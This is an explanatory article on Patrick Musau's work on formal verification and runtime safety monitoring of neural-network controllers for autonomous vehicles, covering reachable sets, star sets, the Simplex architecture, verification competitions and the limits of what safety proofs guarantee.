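# Patrick Musau on what formal verification can guarantee for autonomous systems

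## Musau's position and what a safety proof says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. The proof is about a model of the system, a set of equations or rules that describes its behaviour, so it applies to the real system only as far as the model resembles it. Chip designers have used the technique for decades. Autonomous vehicles are harder to verify because they drive through surroundings that nobody can describe completely, and part of their software is often a neural network, which engineers train on examples instead of writing line by line.

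Patrick Musau, an engineer from Nairobi, worked on this problem at Vanderbilt University, where he joined Taylor Johnson's research group in 2017, according to the university's profile of him. In his doctoral dissertation, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2022), he asks how to construct evidence that an autonomous system satisfies its requirements. The dissertation is the best guide to his own views, because all nineteen publications he lists in it have co-authors and he is first author of four. In October 2021, he and three colleagues gave a talk on the same theme to robot programmers. Its abstract, in the programme of ROSCon's *ROS World 2021* (2021), attributes the slow adoption of autonomous systems in safety-critical settings to the difficulty of finding rigorous grounds for confidence in them. Musau now works at Google on the performance and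 cost of AI applications, according to his web page.

### The loop

An autonomous vehicle operates in a loop. A sensor measures the surroundings, a controller turns the measurement into a command, and the plant (engineers' term for the physical machine being controlled) moves. The movement changes what the sensor measures next. Engineers call the controller a neural-network controller when it is a trained network.

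One controller from Musau's experiments is a small neural network that steers the F1/10, an open-source racing car at one-tenth scale that can exceed 40 miles an hour. The car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, supplies nine distances, each capped at ten metres, at fixed angles between 90 degrees left and 90 degrees right. Two layers of 64 artificial neurons process these nine numbers, and an output layer produces the steering angle.

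*Case Study* (2019), another group's attempt to verify the same kind of car, also has a loop in which a network turns lidar readings into steering commands. The car drives down a hallway with only right-angle turns, and the group held the throttle constant to keep the model and the verification manageable. Simplifications like these are normal. Someone has to choose which parts of reality go into the model, and the proof depends on that choice.

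The loop matters because whether a network's output is safe depends on the vehicle's situation. A steering error of two degrees may be harmless in the middle of a corridor but cause a crash beside a wall. A survey co-written by Johnson therefore separates work on the correctness of the learned component from work on the whole system, in which that component interacts with the physics of the vehicle. Musau's question is about the whole system.

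### What goes into a verification task, and what comes out

In chapter VII of the dissertation, Musau identifies three inputs to a verification task: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a specification.

The system model describes how the machine responds to commands. For the F1/10, Musau and his colleagues started from the kinematic bicycle model, a standard simplification that treats a car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel, and fitted its unknown constants to recorded drives. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) use the fitted model to predict where a steering command will take the car. They also replace exact values with intervals, so the model covers a range of possible cars and disturbances.

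The environment model covers anything outside the machine that affects its safety, such as walls, traffic cones and other vehicles. In the racing experiments, it includes the assumption that an opposing car keeps its speed and direction over a short period.

The specification states what the system must or must not do, for instance that the car must keep a safe distance from obstacles while moving. It often includes timing requirements. Musau gives the example of an airbag, where a slight difference in deployment time can decide whether a passenger lives.

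The classic output is a yes or a no. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the model that breaks the specification. Counterexamples help engineers find the fault, which may be in the car or in the model. A yes is harder to interpret. Musau warns that its value depends heavily on the quality of all three inputs, and adds that the verification software needs checking too, because people write it.

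### Reachable sets and a car that travels for one second

Most of Musau's work uses reachability analysis to prove safety. A state of the car is a list of numbers such as position, heading and speed. The reachable set, *R*, contains all the states that the modelled car can enter within a given time, from given starting states and inputs. The unsafe set, *U*, contains the unsafe states, such as those in which the car overlaps a wall. The modelled car is safe for that length of time exactly when *R* and *U* have no state in common.

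*R* can rarely be computed exactly. Musau notes that exact answers exist for systems whose rates of change are piecewise constant, and for linear systems only when the matrices in their equations have a special structure. A car on a track satisfies neither condition. Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains all of *R* and usually some states that cannot occur.

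If the larger set contains no unsafe states, then neither does *R*, which lies inside it, and the model is safe. If the larger set does contain an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because that state may belong to *R*, in which case the model is unsafe, or only to the surplus. A method that errs only by enlarging the set is sound, meaning that it reports a property as proved only if the property holds in the model. However, it will sometimes return "unknown" for a safe car, which is a third possible result besides "yes" and a counterexample.

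Suppose a car starts on a straight track with a box 1.2 metres ahead, and in the model its speed can vary between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second. In one second it travels at most 1.1 metres, so its reachable positions run from 0 to 1.1 metres and the car is provably safe for that second. If a tool slightly overestimates this range as 0 to 1.15 metres, the proof still holds. If a cruder computation gives 0 to 1.25 metres, the range includes the box and the computation can't prove the car safe, even though the modelled car is just as safe as before. The engineer then has to repeat the computation more precisely.

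If the real car travels at 1.3 metres per second, perhaps because somebody has fitted a stronger battery, it hits the box after 0.92 seconds. The proof is still correct, but it applies to a model that does not match this car.

The other inputs can also be wrong without any sign of it in the proof. The environment model may assume that the box stands still when it is actually sliding towards the car at 0.2 metres per second. Even if the model's speed range is right, a car moving at 1.1 metres per second then hits the box after the same 0.92 seconds. The specification may also be wrong. Suppose "position" in the model means the position of the rear axle, and the bumper is 0.3 metres in front of it. The axle stays short of 1.2 metres, as proved, but the bumper hits the box by the end of the second at every speed in the range.

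The proof also covered only one second. Even with all three inputs correct, a car that holds 1.1 metres per second reaches the box after 1.09 seconds. Engineers have to choose how long the proof covers, called the reach time, and a longer reach time generally makes the over-approximation looser.

### Why tests cannot stand in for the set

The obvious alternative is to drive the car, or simulate it, many times and count the crashes. Each run tests one starting position, one sequence of speeds and one set of disturbances. A thousand runs of the toy car cover only a thousand of the infinitely many paths that the interval from 0.9 to 1.1 allows. A reachable set covers every starting state, disturbance and parameter value that the model admits. Musau borrows the point from Eugene Asarin and colleagues, who credit reachability analysis with "a completeness or coverage that a finite number of simulations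 cannot deliver".

Statistics can narrow the gap only up to a point. If 3,000 independent runs under realistic conditions end without a crash, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a crash per run is below about one in a thousand. That is reassuring for a toy, but the customary target for catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion hours. Showing that a system meets this target with the same confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single vehicle. Musau cites a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli whose title calls it infeasible to quantify the reliability of life-critical software. He also quotes a warning against treating reliability as safety, since software that fails often may do no harm if the failures have no hazardous consequences, while software that almost never fails is unsafe if the rare failure is catastrophic.

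Unlike a proof, however, a road test does not depend on a model, because it uses the actual car, with its actual battery and bumper. Ten runs of the fast car would have exposed the error that the proof could not. Musau calls tests essential. He recommends them where formal verification is impossible, ill-defined or too costly, and for checking how faithful the model is, which a proof cannot do for itself.

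### A credible argument instead of a complete proof

In chapter I, Musau calls it "unrealistic to believe that one will ever verify all parts" of an autonomous system. He cites *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau et al., 2018), which he and his colleagues had published four years earlier. He says engineers can still show that a system reaches an acceptable level of safety and is as safe as reasonably practicable.

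He takes the reasoning behind this from John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International. A safety engineer has finite resources to consider a potentially infinite number of things that could go wrong, so an absolute guarantee is impossible. The engineer should therefore aim for the most credible argument that the system will do no harm, putting in effort in proportion to the risk and requiring more rigorous evidence where the possible failure is more serious.

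Engineers set out such arguments in an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence from its design and construction, and an argument that explains why the evidence is enough to establish the claim. Large cases split the claim into sub-claims, each with its own support, and engineers often draw them as diagrams. For the toy car, the claim is that it will not hit the box within the next second. The evidence includes the reachability result, speed measurements from the real car, and a check that the box is fixed to the floor. The argument has to connect these and, in particular, explain why the measurements justify an upper limit of 1.1 metres per second for every battery the car may carry. A reviewer could find the weakness in that explanation without knowing anything about differential equations.

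In Musau's terms, verification means checking whether engineers are building the system right, and validation means checking whether they are building the right system. Engineers can use the reachable set to answer the verification question for the model. The bumper is a validation problem, and no amount of computation on the wrong specification will reveal it.

A weakness of the principle is that "credible" and "in proportion" leave a great deal to judgement. Chapter I sets no threshold for an acceptable level of safety, so a company in a hurry and a cautious regulator could both claim to follow it. But on Musau's account, no autonomous vehicle can meet a standard of complete verification, so demanding one would give nobody a reason to prefer a well-argued case to a poor one.

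Given the same admission, Musau does not think proof before deployment can settle the matter. Such proof, called design-time verification, can expose an error before it hurts anybody, and when it succeeds it covers every behaviour of the model. But the available methods are hard to apply to large neural networks. Even if they weren't, Musau argues, results about a model may carry over only partly to the running vehicle, because its designers cannot anticipate every situation it will meet. He therefore wants monitors that check during operation whether the design-time assumptions still hold. In his own designs, a simpler controller takes over when the predicted behaviour is unsafe (the Simplex architecture). On the toy track, a monitor that measured 1.3 metres per second a tenth of a second after the start would have detected the broken speed assumption with 1.07 metres still to go.

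## Proving a neural-network controller safe before deployment

Musau helped develop some of the tools whose limits he describes. In 2019 he, Hoang-Dung Tran and others in Johnson's group published a way to compute every output a neural network can give for a set of inputs, using a mathematical object called a star set. That year he and three colleagues also published a paper on verifying complete loops in which a network controls a physical system. The group's software, the Neural Network Verification tool (NNV), handles both tasks. In *NNV* (2020), Tran, Yang, Musau and colleagues tested it on networks that give aircraft turning advice to avoid collisions and on a car's adaptive cruise control.

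### Once around the loop

Reachability analysis sends a whole region of possible sensor readings through the network at once, so the computer needs a compact description of the region. A star set consists of a centre *c*, a few directions *v*₁ to *v*ₘ, and linear inequalities that limit how far a point may lie along each direction. Its points have the form

*x* = *c* + *a*₁*v*₁ + … + *a*ₘ*v*ₘ

for all values of *a*₁ to *a*ₘ that satisfy the inequalities. A short list of numbers thus describes infinitely many points.

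A layer of the network first multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants. This step takes little computation for a star set, because the tool only applies the weights to the centre and the directions and adds the constants to the centre. The inequalities stay the same. The layer then applies an activation function, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a neuron's input is positive at some points of the set and negative at others, the exact method cuts the set in two where the input is zero. The neuron outputs its input on the positive piece and zero on the negative piece. Both pieces are star sets, and the tool passes them on to the next neuron.

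Suppose a car is between 0.2 metres right and 0.4 metres left of the centre line, so its offset *x* lies between −0.2 and 0.4. One neuron outputs the offset if the car is on the left and zero otherwise, and a second does the same for the right. The controller shifts the car by half the offset, back towards the line. Written as a star set, the offset is *x* = 0.1 + 0.3*a*, with *a* between −1 and 1. The set is split at *a* = −1/3, where the offset is zero. In both pieces the shift is −0.05 − 0.15*a*. The plant model adds this to the old offset to get a new offset of 0.05 + 0.15*a*, which lies between −0.1 and 0.2. This range is half as wide as the original, and it becomes the network's input in the next round.

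A cruder tool might store only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. It would compute a shift between −0.2 and 0.1, add this to the old range, and get −0.4 to 0.5. That range allows for a car at the far left that steers further left, which this controller never does. The star set excludes this case because it expresses the offset and the shift through the same *a*.

Cutting can double the number of pieces at each neuron whose input can have either sign, so twenty such neurons can produce about a million pieces. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, note that in the worst case the count grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A faster method makes no cuts and instead encloses the graph of the ReLU in a triangle. For an input *x* between a negative lower limit *l* and a positive upper limit *u*,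 it allows any output *y* that satisfies *y* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ *x* and *y* ≤ *u*(*x* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). In the toy example, this lets the first neuron output up to 0.13 when the car is exactly on the line, where the real neuron outputs zero. The final range is still −0.1 to 0.2, so the approximation doesn't widen it here. In a deep network, the extra values from one layer enter the next, and the final set may include an unsafe state that no run can reach.

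The exact method is both sound and complete, so given enough time it will confirm every property that holds. The triangle method is sound but incomplete, and may answer "unknown". Musau reports that sound and complete methods typically scale badly, while incomplete ones have worked well in many settings. In practice, tools combine the two kinds. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that NNV's developers had it first run simulations to search for a counterexample, then try a loose set, then a tighter one, and finally the exact method where possible, until time ran out.

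NNV can compute the loop exactly if the plant's next state is a weighted sum of its present state and the command. For other plants, NNV over-approximates, using star sets for the network and zonotopes for the physics. Zonotopes are roughly star sets whose only limits are a fixed range for each *a*.

### An underwater vehicle

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues applied the method to a simulated vehicle that inspects pipelines in *Case Study: Safety Verification of an Unmanned Underwater Vehicle* (2020). The obstacles were boxes with one-metre edges, and the specification required the vehicle to stay more than two metres from the centre of the box at every step.

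The controller was a network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons, which the group had trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with numerical rewards). Its two inputs were the distance to the obstacle and the closest point of approach, a measure of how near the vehicle will pass on its current course. Another function converted the network's four outputs into a change of heading and a speed.

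The group could not verify the simulator's own version of this system because the sonar, that further function and the low-level control were too nonlinear, so they built a substitute. They replaced the sonar with a network with seven hidden layers of ten neurons, and the function with another network with 50 hidden neurons. They replaced the vehicle with a linear model with eight state variables, fitted to recorded manoeuvres. On a separate manoeuvre, the linear model's position differed from the simulator's by about 0.6 metres on average, for a vehicle two metres long.

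For each second of travel, the algorithm passed the set of possible positions through the three networks exactly, which could produce many star sets. It applied the plant model to each one, then drew a single box around all the results. This kept the number of sets from multiplying but made the result inexact.

In three of four scenarios, the group proved the vehicle safe until it had cleared the obstacle, after 24, 29 and 30 seconds. In the fourth, the vehicle started 17 metres from the box, heading towards it. The computed set touched the forbidden zone at the eleventh second, so the result was inconclusive.

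In thirty seconds, at its average speed of 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle covers about 45 metres, far more than it needs to go round a box. But each proof covers only a very small range of starting states, because the group let each of the eight variables vary by only 0.0001 either way. They argue that the scenarios represent all others with the same distance and closest approach, since the controller responds only to those two quantities. However, the vehicle's motion also depends on the eight variables. They call the method scalable but report no computing time, so it is hard to judge how long a larger starting set would take to verify.

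### Boxes that grow

Musau stresses that verifying a control loop takes more than joining a network verifier to an existing reachability tool. Each step starts from the over-approximation from the previous step, so the excess error accumulates, which engineers call the wrapping effect.

If a plant turns a square region of states by 45 degrees at each step without changing its size, a tool that can store only upright boxes has to draw one around the tilted square. That box is as wide as the square's diagonal, which is √2 times the side. The next step turns the whole box, empty corners included, and the tool draws a new box around it. After eight steps, the true set has turned a full circle and is back where it started, but the tool's box is 16 times as wide as the original square and has 256 times its area.

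The underwater study drew a box of this kind every second. At the toy example's growth rate, a box 0.0002 units wide would grow to more than six units in 30 steps, so starting with a small box helps a great deal.

A more recent example comes from ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition in which developers run their verification tools on shared problems. One category covers systems controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem in which a spacecraft must obey a speed limit for 40 seconds as it approaches another spacecraft. Simulated runs look stable, but when CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, computes the reachable set, the set "explodes over time", and CORA returns "unknown" after 95 seconds of computing.

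One remedy is to split the starting set into small pieces and analyse each separately. The proof with CORA required such splitting for a robot that steers round an obstacle, and it took 412 seconds. The proof took 2.3 seconds for a second controller of the same size, which its designers had trained on sets of states instead of single states. Training a controller to be easy to verify may therefore help more than a faster verifier would, at least for small networks. In 2022 Musau judged that such training did not yet work for state-of-the-art networks.

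### Scale

Musau's other main concern is the size of the systems. He wrote in 2022 that most existing tools were geared towards relatively small subsystems, while some ordinary cars already ran on more than 100 million lines of code.

Verification is difficult partly because the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to check it, but no known algorithm can find a counterexample, or rule one out, in reasonable time for every network. A set of test problems that Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed to VNN-COMP shows why. He turned logical formulas into networks so that some input produces the forbidden output exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore be fast on all such formulas, and computer scientists have looked for a method that fast for more than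 fifty years without finding one. This is a worst-case result, so a particular controller may still be easy to verify.

Each new variable also multiplies the number of states. If an engineer divides every variable into ten ranges, two variables give 100 combinations, and the twelve variables that describe a quadrotor drone give a trillion.

Camera inputs make verification harder. Musau points out that a colour image of width *W* and height *H* can take 256^(*W* × *H* × 3) values, because each pixel has three colour values, each with 256 levels. For an image 224 pixels square, that number has more than 362,000 digits. This rules out checking images one by one, but it matters less for set-based methods, since even a small star set contains infinitely many points. The computation these methods need depends more on how many neurons they have to split. The harder problem is describing the set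 of images the vehicle might see.

Some researchers get around this by using a second network to generate the images. One VNN-COMP benchmark joins such a generator to the controller of an aircraft that taxis by camera. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The proof covers only images the generator can produce.

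### Verifying the parts separately

Engineers may not need to verify a large system in one piece. They can write a contract for each component, stating what it guarantees and what it assumes. A camera system might guarantee a distance reading within ten centimetres of the truth, assuming daylight. A braking controller might guarantee to stop the car in time, assuming readings at least that accurate. The engineers prove each contract separately and check that the camera's guarantee meets the controller's assumption, so they don't have to trace every possible image through to the brakes.

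Musau agrees that these assume-guarantee contracts make verification more manageable, and notes that they have worked for digital circuits, embedded systems and conventional software. But in 2022 he saw no adequate theory of them for learned components. In an example he borrows from Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, one network interprets lidar data, another interprets camera images, and each meets its specification under certain assumptions. Nobody had an effective way to determine when using both would make the whole system more reliable.

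The reply also assumes that somebody can prove the camera's contract, and that proof is the hardest part for a learned camera system. Hai Duong and colleagues have since applied assume-guarantee reasoning to verifying neural networks, in work that Ladner and colleagues cite. That may help with the proof for a single network, but Seshia's question is about how different components combine.

### The competitions in 2025 and 2026

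Musau's remarks about scale now look dated for networks verified on their own. The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters. As in 2025, the best tools computed quick, loose bounds on graphics processors and split a problem into cases when the bounds were too loose. Vibecheck came second. Stanley Bak, a member of Musau's doctoral committee, and Doug Wehbe had the AI system Claude Code write it over two months. NNV came fifth, with 1,991 problems solved. *NNV3* (2026) describes how its developers have since extended it to more kinds of network.

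The 94% should be read with some care because the entrants vote on which problems count. Almost a third of the problems concern small text classifiers with 128 hidden neurons, and a deliberately minimal tool solved 46% of the track. Many of the image problems test only whether small changes to one picture can alter the network's answer. Even on such problems, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each, for six image classifiers trained with verification in mind. The organisers also recorded 94 results from the fourth-placed tool as wrong or lacking a counterexample, which supports Musau's warning that verifiers need checking too. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check.

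Verification of complete control loops has advanced more slowly. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) recorded better results than the year before and speed-ups of up to ten times. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools on twelve benchmarks. The 2026 round used the same benchmarks with four tools, and NNV did not take part. CORA's developers tried 23 variants of the benchmarks, proved 14, found counterexamples for seven and left two open. Nineteen variants took less than ten seconds each, and the quadrotor took 33 seconds. To prove that a cart could balance a pole, however, they had to shrink the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original region.

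The reports support Musau's assessment of closed-loop systems. No plant in the 2026 benchmarks has more than twelve state variables, and no proof has to cover more than 40 seconds. The spacecraft's controller, among the largest in the set, has about 68,000 parameters, while the largest network in VNN-COMP has roughly two thousand times as many. Sasaki and colleagues write that reasoning about networks inside physical systems "remains a key challenge", the same words Musau used in 2022 about scaling such verification methods.

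## Checking safety while the vehicle runs

Musau responds to these limits by leaving the network unverified and using a monitor to check each of its commands just before the car carries it out. The monitor needs a model of the car and its surroundings but no knowledge of the network, so the network's size doesn't matter. He and his colleagues used the same monitor on a lidar network with fewer than 5,000 parameters and a camera network with about 1.6 million.

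Monitoring also suits a network that keeps learning after deployment. Each update changes the network, so a proof about one version does not cover the next, but a check on the command itself works the same way whichever version produced it. Musau and his colleagues expect their method to need only minimal changes for such networks, though they left testing this to future work.

Many runtime monitors check a record of the system's behaviour against a rule, such as "always stay half a metre from the wall". For a car, an alarm that goes off after the rule is broken may come too late. Musau therefore computes a reachable set while the car is driving and checks it for possible future collisions.

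An alarm is useful only if something can act on it. In the Simplex architecture, switching logic hands control to a simpler safety controller when the main controller is about to do something dangerous. Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues described the architecture in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while it runs. Musau compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene. He repeats a remark by Stanley Bak and colleagues that safe switching logic is easy to design, because it can use the safety controller all the time. It is harder to design safe logic that lets the main controller run as much as possible.

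### One second of driving in 25 milliseconds

In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers* (2022), Musau, Hamilton and colleagues built such a system for the F1/10. The learned controller steers, and a separate program holds the speed constant. The car receives a command every 50 milliseconds, and the monitor has 25 milliseconds to check each one.

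The monitor starts from the car's present state and assumes that the car will hold the proposed command for one second. It predicts the motion with the bicycle model, whose main equations are

*x*′ = *v* cos *θ*,  *y*′ = *v* sin *θ*,  *θ*′ = *v* tan(*δ*) / 0.45

Here *x* and *y* give the position, *v* is the speed, *θ* the heading and *δ* the steering angle. The prime means "rate of change", and 0.45 metres is the distance between the axles. A fourth equation describes how the speed responds to the throttle.

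The algorithm, an extension of one that Bak, Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, encloses the motion in a chain of boxes. For each short time step, it works out how fast each side of the current box could move outwards and moves the side accordingly. The first pass divides one second of motion into ten steps, producing ten boxes. If time remains, the algorithm starts again with steps half as long, so the fifth pass has 160 boxes.

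A simplified calculation shows why shorter steps help. At one metre per second with the wheels turned by 24 degrees, the car's heading changes by one radian (57 degrees) in a second, and the car ends up 0.46 metres to the side of its original line. Its sideways speed grows throughout the turn. If the algorithm treated the whole second as one step, it would have to allow for both the lowest and highest sideways speeds throughout, so it could only place the car between 0 and 0.84 metres to the side. With ten steps, the range narrows to between 0.42 and 0.50 metres, and with 160 steps it is about half a centimetre wide. A wall 0.48 metres to the side would cause a false alarm on the first pass but not on the fifth.

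The monitor checks each box against the walls and obstacles as soon as the box is computed. If a box overlaps one of them, the monitor abandons the pass and tries again with shorter steps, in case the overlap comes only from the over-approximation. It stops retrying when the steps become too short for reliable arithmetic, or when it estimates that another pass would overrun the time limit. If the overlap is still there, the safety controller takes over. The learned controller regains control only after its commands have passed the check for 25 control periods, or 1.25 seconds, which prevents rapid switching between the two.

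The monitor must finish a pass for its result to be sound, so it sometimes runs late. The group used ordinary Linux, which does not guarantee when a program will run. The average share of late checks stayed below 2% in every setting on the car's computer, and reached 4.7% on the laptop, which was also running the simulator.

### 1,440 simulated runs and 80 real ones

The group tested four learned controllers, all trained without obstacles. Two learned to imitate a program that follows the middle of the track, one using camera images and the other using nine lidar distances. The other two learned by reinforcement, with rewards for progress around the track. One was a network of the same design as the lidar imitator, and the other was a single table of weights applied to 271 lidar distances.

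In simulation, each controller drove at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second, with and without six randomly placed traffic cones. The monitor knew where the cones were. Of 1,440 one-minute runs, 93 (6.5%) ended in a collision. The two imitators crashed in 53 of their 240 runs at the highest speed (22%). The other 1,200 runs produced 40 collisions (about 3%). Musau and colleagues report that a longer reach time eliminated the 53 collisions in later experiments.

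They then ran the real car 80 times at the two lower speeds, without cones, and saw no collisions. If the runs were independent, the chance of a collision under those easier conditions is below about 4% per run, with 95% confidence. But the learned controllers did little of the driving. The table shows the share of time they were in control on an empty track, with 25 milliseconds for each check.

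| Learned controller | Simulator, 0.5 m/s | Real car, 0.5 m/s | Simulator, 1.0 m/s | Real car, 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, imitation | 94% | 12% | 80% | 10% |
| Lidar network, imitation | 100% | 24% | 95% | 14% |
| Lidar network, reinforcement | 50% | 26% | 10% | 10% |
| Table of weights, reinforcement | 69% | 21% | 50% | 24% |

The main reason was that most of the laboratory track was less than a metre wide, while the simulated track was at least two metres wide everywhere. The prediction assumes that the car holds its steering angle for a second, and in such a narrow space it will usually show the car hitting a wall, even if the controller would have corrected the steering in time. The controllers also performed poorly when moved from simulation to the real car. The 80 runs are good evidence that the monitor can run fast enough on a small onboard computer. But the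 car came close to the trivial solution that Bak and colleagues had described, so as a test of safety the runs mostly tested the safety controller.

### What the guarantee covers

The study's abstract attributes "provable guarantees of safety" to the reachability algorithm, yet the simulated car crashed 93 times. Both can be true because the algorithm proves only that the modelled car will not hit anything if it holds its present command for one second. To guarantee that the car never crashes, the group would have to prove that after every command the algorithm accepts, the safety controller can still prevent a crash for as long as necessary.

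Suppose the car is driving at 1.5 metres per second towards a wall 1.6 metres away, with no room to turn. In one second it would travel 1.5 metres, so the command passes. After 50 milliseconds the wall is 1.525 metres away, and the next command passes too. After another 50 milliseconds the distance is 1.45 metres, and the safety controller takes over. If the floor is slippery and the car needs 1.5 metres to stop, it will hit the wall, although every check was correct. A reach time of 1.2 seconds would have covered 1.8 metres, so the safety controller would have started braking at 1.6 metres and stopped the car ten centimetres from the wall.

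The same thing may well have happened in the simulator. The group chose a reach time of one second because the real car could stop within that time from speeds below 1.5 metres per second. They later explained that friction in the simulator was quite different and required a longer reach time.

In robotics, an inevitable collision state is one from which every possible path leads to a crash. The slippery car is in one when the monitor raises the alarm. To rule out such states, a method must account for the car's dynamics and predict how the surroundings will change, both over an unlimited time. Musau's monitor does both, but only over a limited time, because nobody can compute this kind of reachable set for an unlimited time. A longer reach time therefore only makes these states less likely.

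The safety controller is a further weak point, because the group did not verify it. They chose the disparity extender, a program that had won an F1/10 race in April 2019. It steers towards the widest gap it can find, which often takes it close to walls and other cars. When the group later monitored it as an ordinary controller, their own check classed between 8% and 38% of its commands as unsafe, depending on the setting. The 2014 version of the reachability algorithm relied on Lyapunov theory, a mathematical way of proving that a controller keeps a system within a certain region, but the racing version has no such proof for its safety controller.

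Musau and his colleagues acknowledge this near the end of the study, where they write that the algorithm "possesses provable guarantees, our architecture does not". This agrees with the abstract, read carefully. Musau's claim in the dissertation's list of contributions, that the monitor provides "provable guarantees of safety for systems that make use of machine learning controllers", is harder to defend. The concession is more accurate, and anyone who cites the work as proof that a learned controller can race safely is relying on the dissertation's claim instead.

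### Opponents that move

In their second study, Musau and colleagues added other cars to the track. The monitor computes a reachable set for each opponent, assuming the opponent keeps its speed and direction for the next second. It then adds these sets to the walls and obstacles that the car must avoid.

The check, as the paper defines it, compares everywhere the car could be during the second with everywhere the opponent could be during that second. This is cautious, because two cars can pass through the same place at different times without colliding. If one car follows 0.4 metres behind another and both travel at 0.5 metres per second, the rear car covers the stretch from 0 to 0.5 metres and the front car covers the stretch from 0.4 to 0.9. The stretches overlap, so the check would reject the command even though the gap never shrinks.

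The group compared races with and without the Simplex architecture, using the camera network, the disparity extender and pure pursuit (a standard program that follows a fixed path). They ran each of 36 settings five times. The number of runs with a collision, added up from their results, was as follows:

| Main controller | Without Simplex | With Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
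| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Disparity extender | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| All | 81 of 180 | 22 of 180 |

The architecture prevented most collisions, including all of them for pure pursuit. The paper also reports a meaningful decrease in collisions for the other two controllers, but its figures show an increase for the disparity extender. All ten of that controller's collisions with Simplex happened in the races with fewer cars at 0.5 metres per second. The car crashed in every one of those races, though it had never crashed at that setting without Simplex.

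The paper does not explain this. The safety controller in this study was a slower version of the disparity extender, limited to 0.3 metres per second and programmed to stop within half a metre of an obstacle. The opponents drove at 0.5 metres per second, so they may have run into the car after it slowed or stopped in front of them. If so, the monitor and the fallback worked as intended and the car still crashed, because braking is not always safe on a track with traffic.

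The camera network's twelve remaining collisions also came from the races with fewer cars. In later experiments, the group eliminated all collisions by using a much longer reach time, but the safety controller then drove far more of the time. They call this acceptable in some contexts but not always desirable.

### Planning with reachable sets

A monitor can only accept or reject a command. In chapter VI of the dissertation, Musau uses reachable sets at an earlier stage, to plan where the car should go. His method is model predictive control, in which a computer works out the best sequence of commands for the next short period, carries out the first part, and then plans again with new measurements.

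Such planning is easier if the free space is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the space stays inside it. The free space on a track with bends and other cars is rarely convex. Musau's program therefore collects the nearby obstacle points from the lidar, adds the predicted positions of opponents, and looks for straight lines that separate these points from the car and its next target. The lines enclose a polygon, and the planner must keep the car inside it while getting close to the target and driving as fast as it can.

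The choice of lines affects how much area the car has to drive in. In one test with two lines, a program that searched for better lines gave the car more than four times as much area as one that accepted any valid pair. But the search takes time, which is limited while the car is racing.

This design should need fewer emergency interventions, since the plan takes other cars into account from the start, but it does not prove safety. The method again computes the opponents' sets by assuming constant speed and direction, and the simulator supplied the exact position of every car. The method also does not ensure that the program can find a suitable polygon at the next step, when an opponent may have closed the gap.

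### Less cautious monitors

Musau's monitor is cautious largely because it assumes that the car will hold its command for a full second, although the network will send another in 50 milliseconds. The monitor could instead predict the network's later commands, as the design-time tools do, but it would then have to predict what the sensors will measure. Musau and his colleagues point out that for a network that uses camera images, nobody has a good way to produce the images the camera would capture from each possible position. An image generator like the one in the taxiing-aircraft benchmark could produce only some of them.

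Hamilton–Jacobi reachability avoids the assumption by working backwards from crashes to find every state from which some disturbance could force a crash whatever the controller did. Mathematically, this is a game between the controller and the disturbance. During the drive, the monitor needs to intervene only when the car is about to enter this set of states, so it does not reject a command merely because holding it for a second would be unsafe. The method also deals directly with inevitable collision states, at least for the period it covers.

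The drawback is the amount of computation. The standard approach stores a value for every point on a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, the grid for the car's four state variables has 100 million points, and one opponent's position and velocity would add four more variables. In the second study, Musau and his colleagues call the method attractive for systems with few variables, but say they know of no version with strong guarantees about computing time. However, the dissertation's comparison of 14 monitoring tools lists one such version, which runs on a programmable chip.

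Statistical methods give up the proof to gain speed. Musau describes how Ross Allen and colleagues trained simple machine-learning models to estimate reachable sets, which cut the computing time by a factor of about 10,000. The estimates are usually right, and engineers can measure how often, but an estimate that leaves out a reachable state may let a dangerous command through. That tradeoff could be reasonable for a car whose exact monitor switches to the fallback 80% of the time, but it would be harder to justify where the proof is the main reason for having a monitor.

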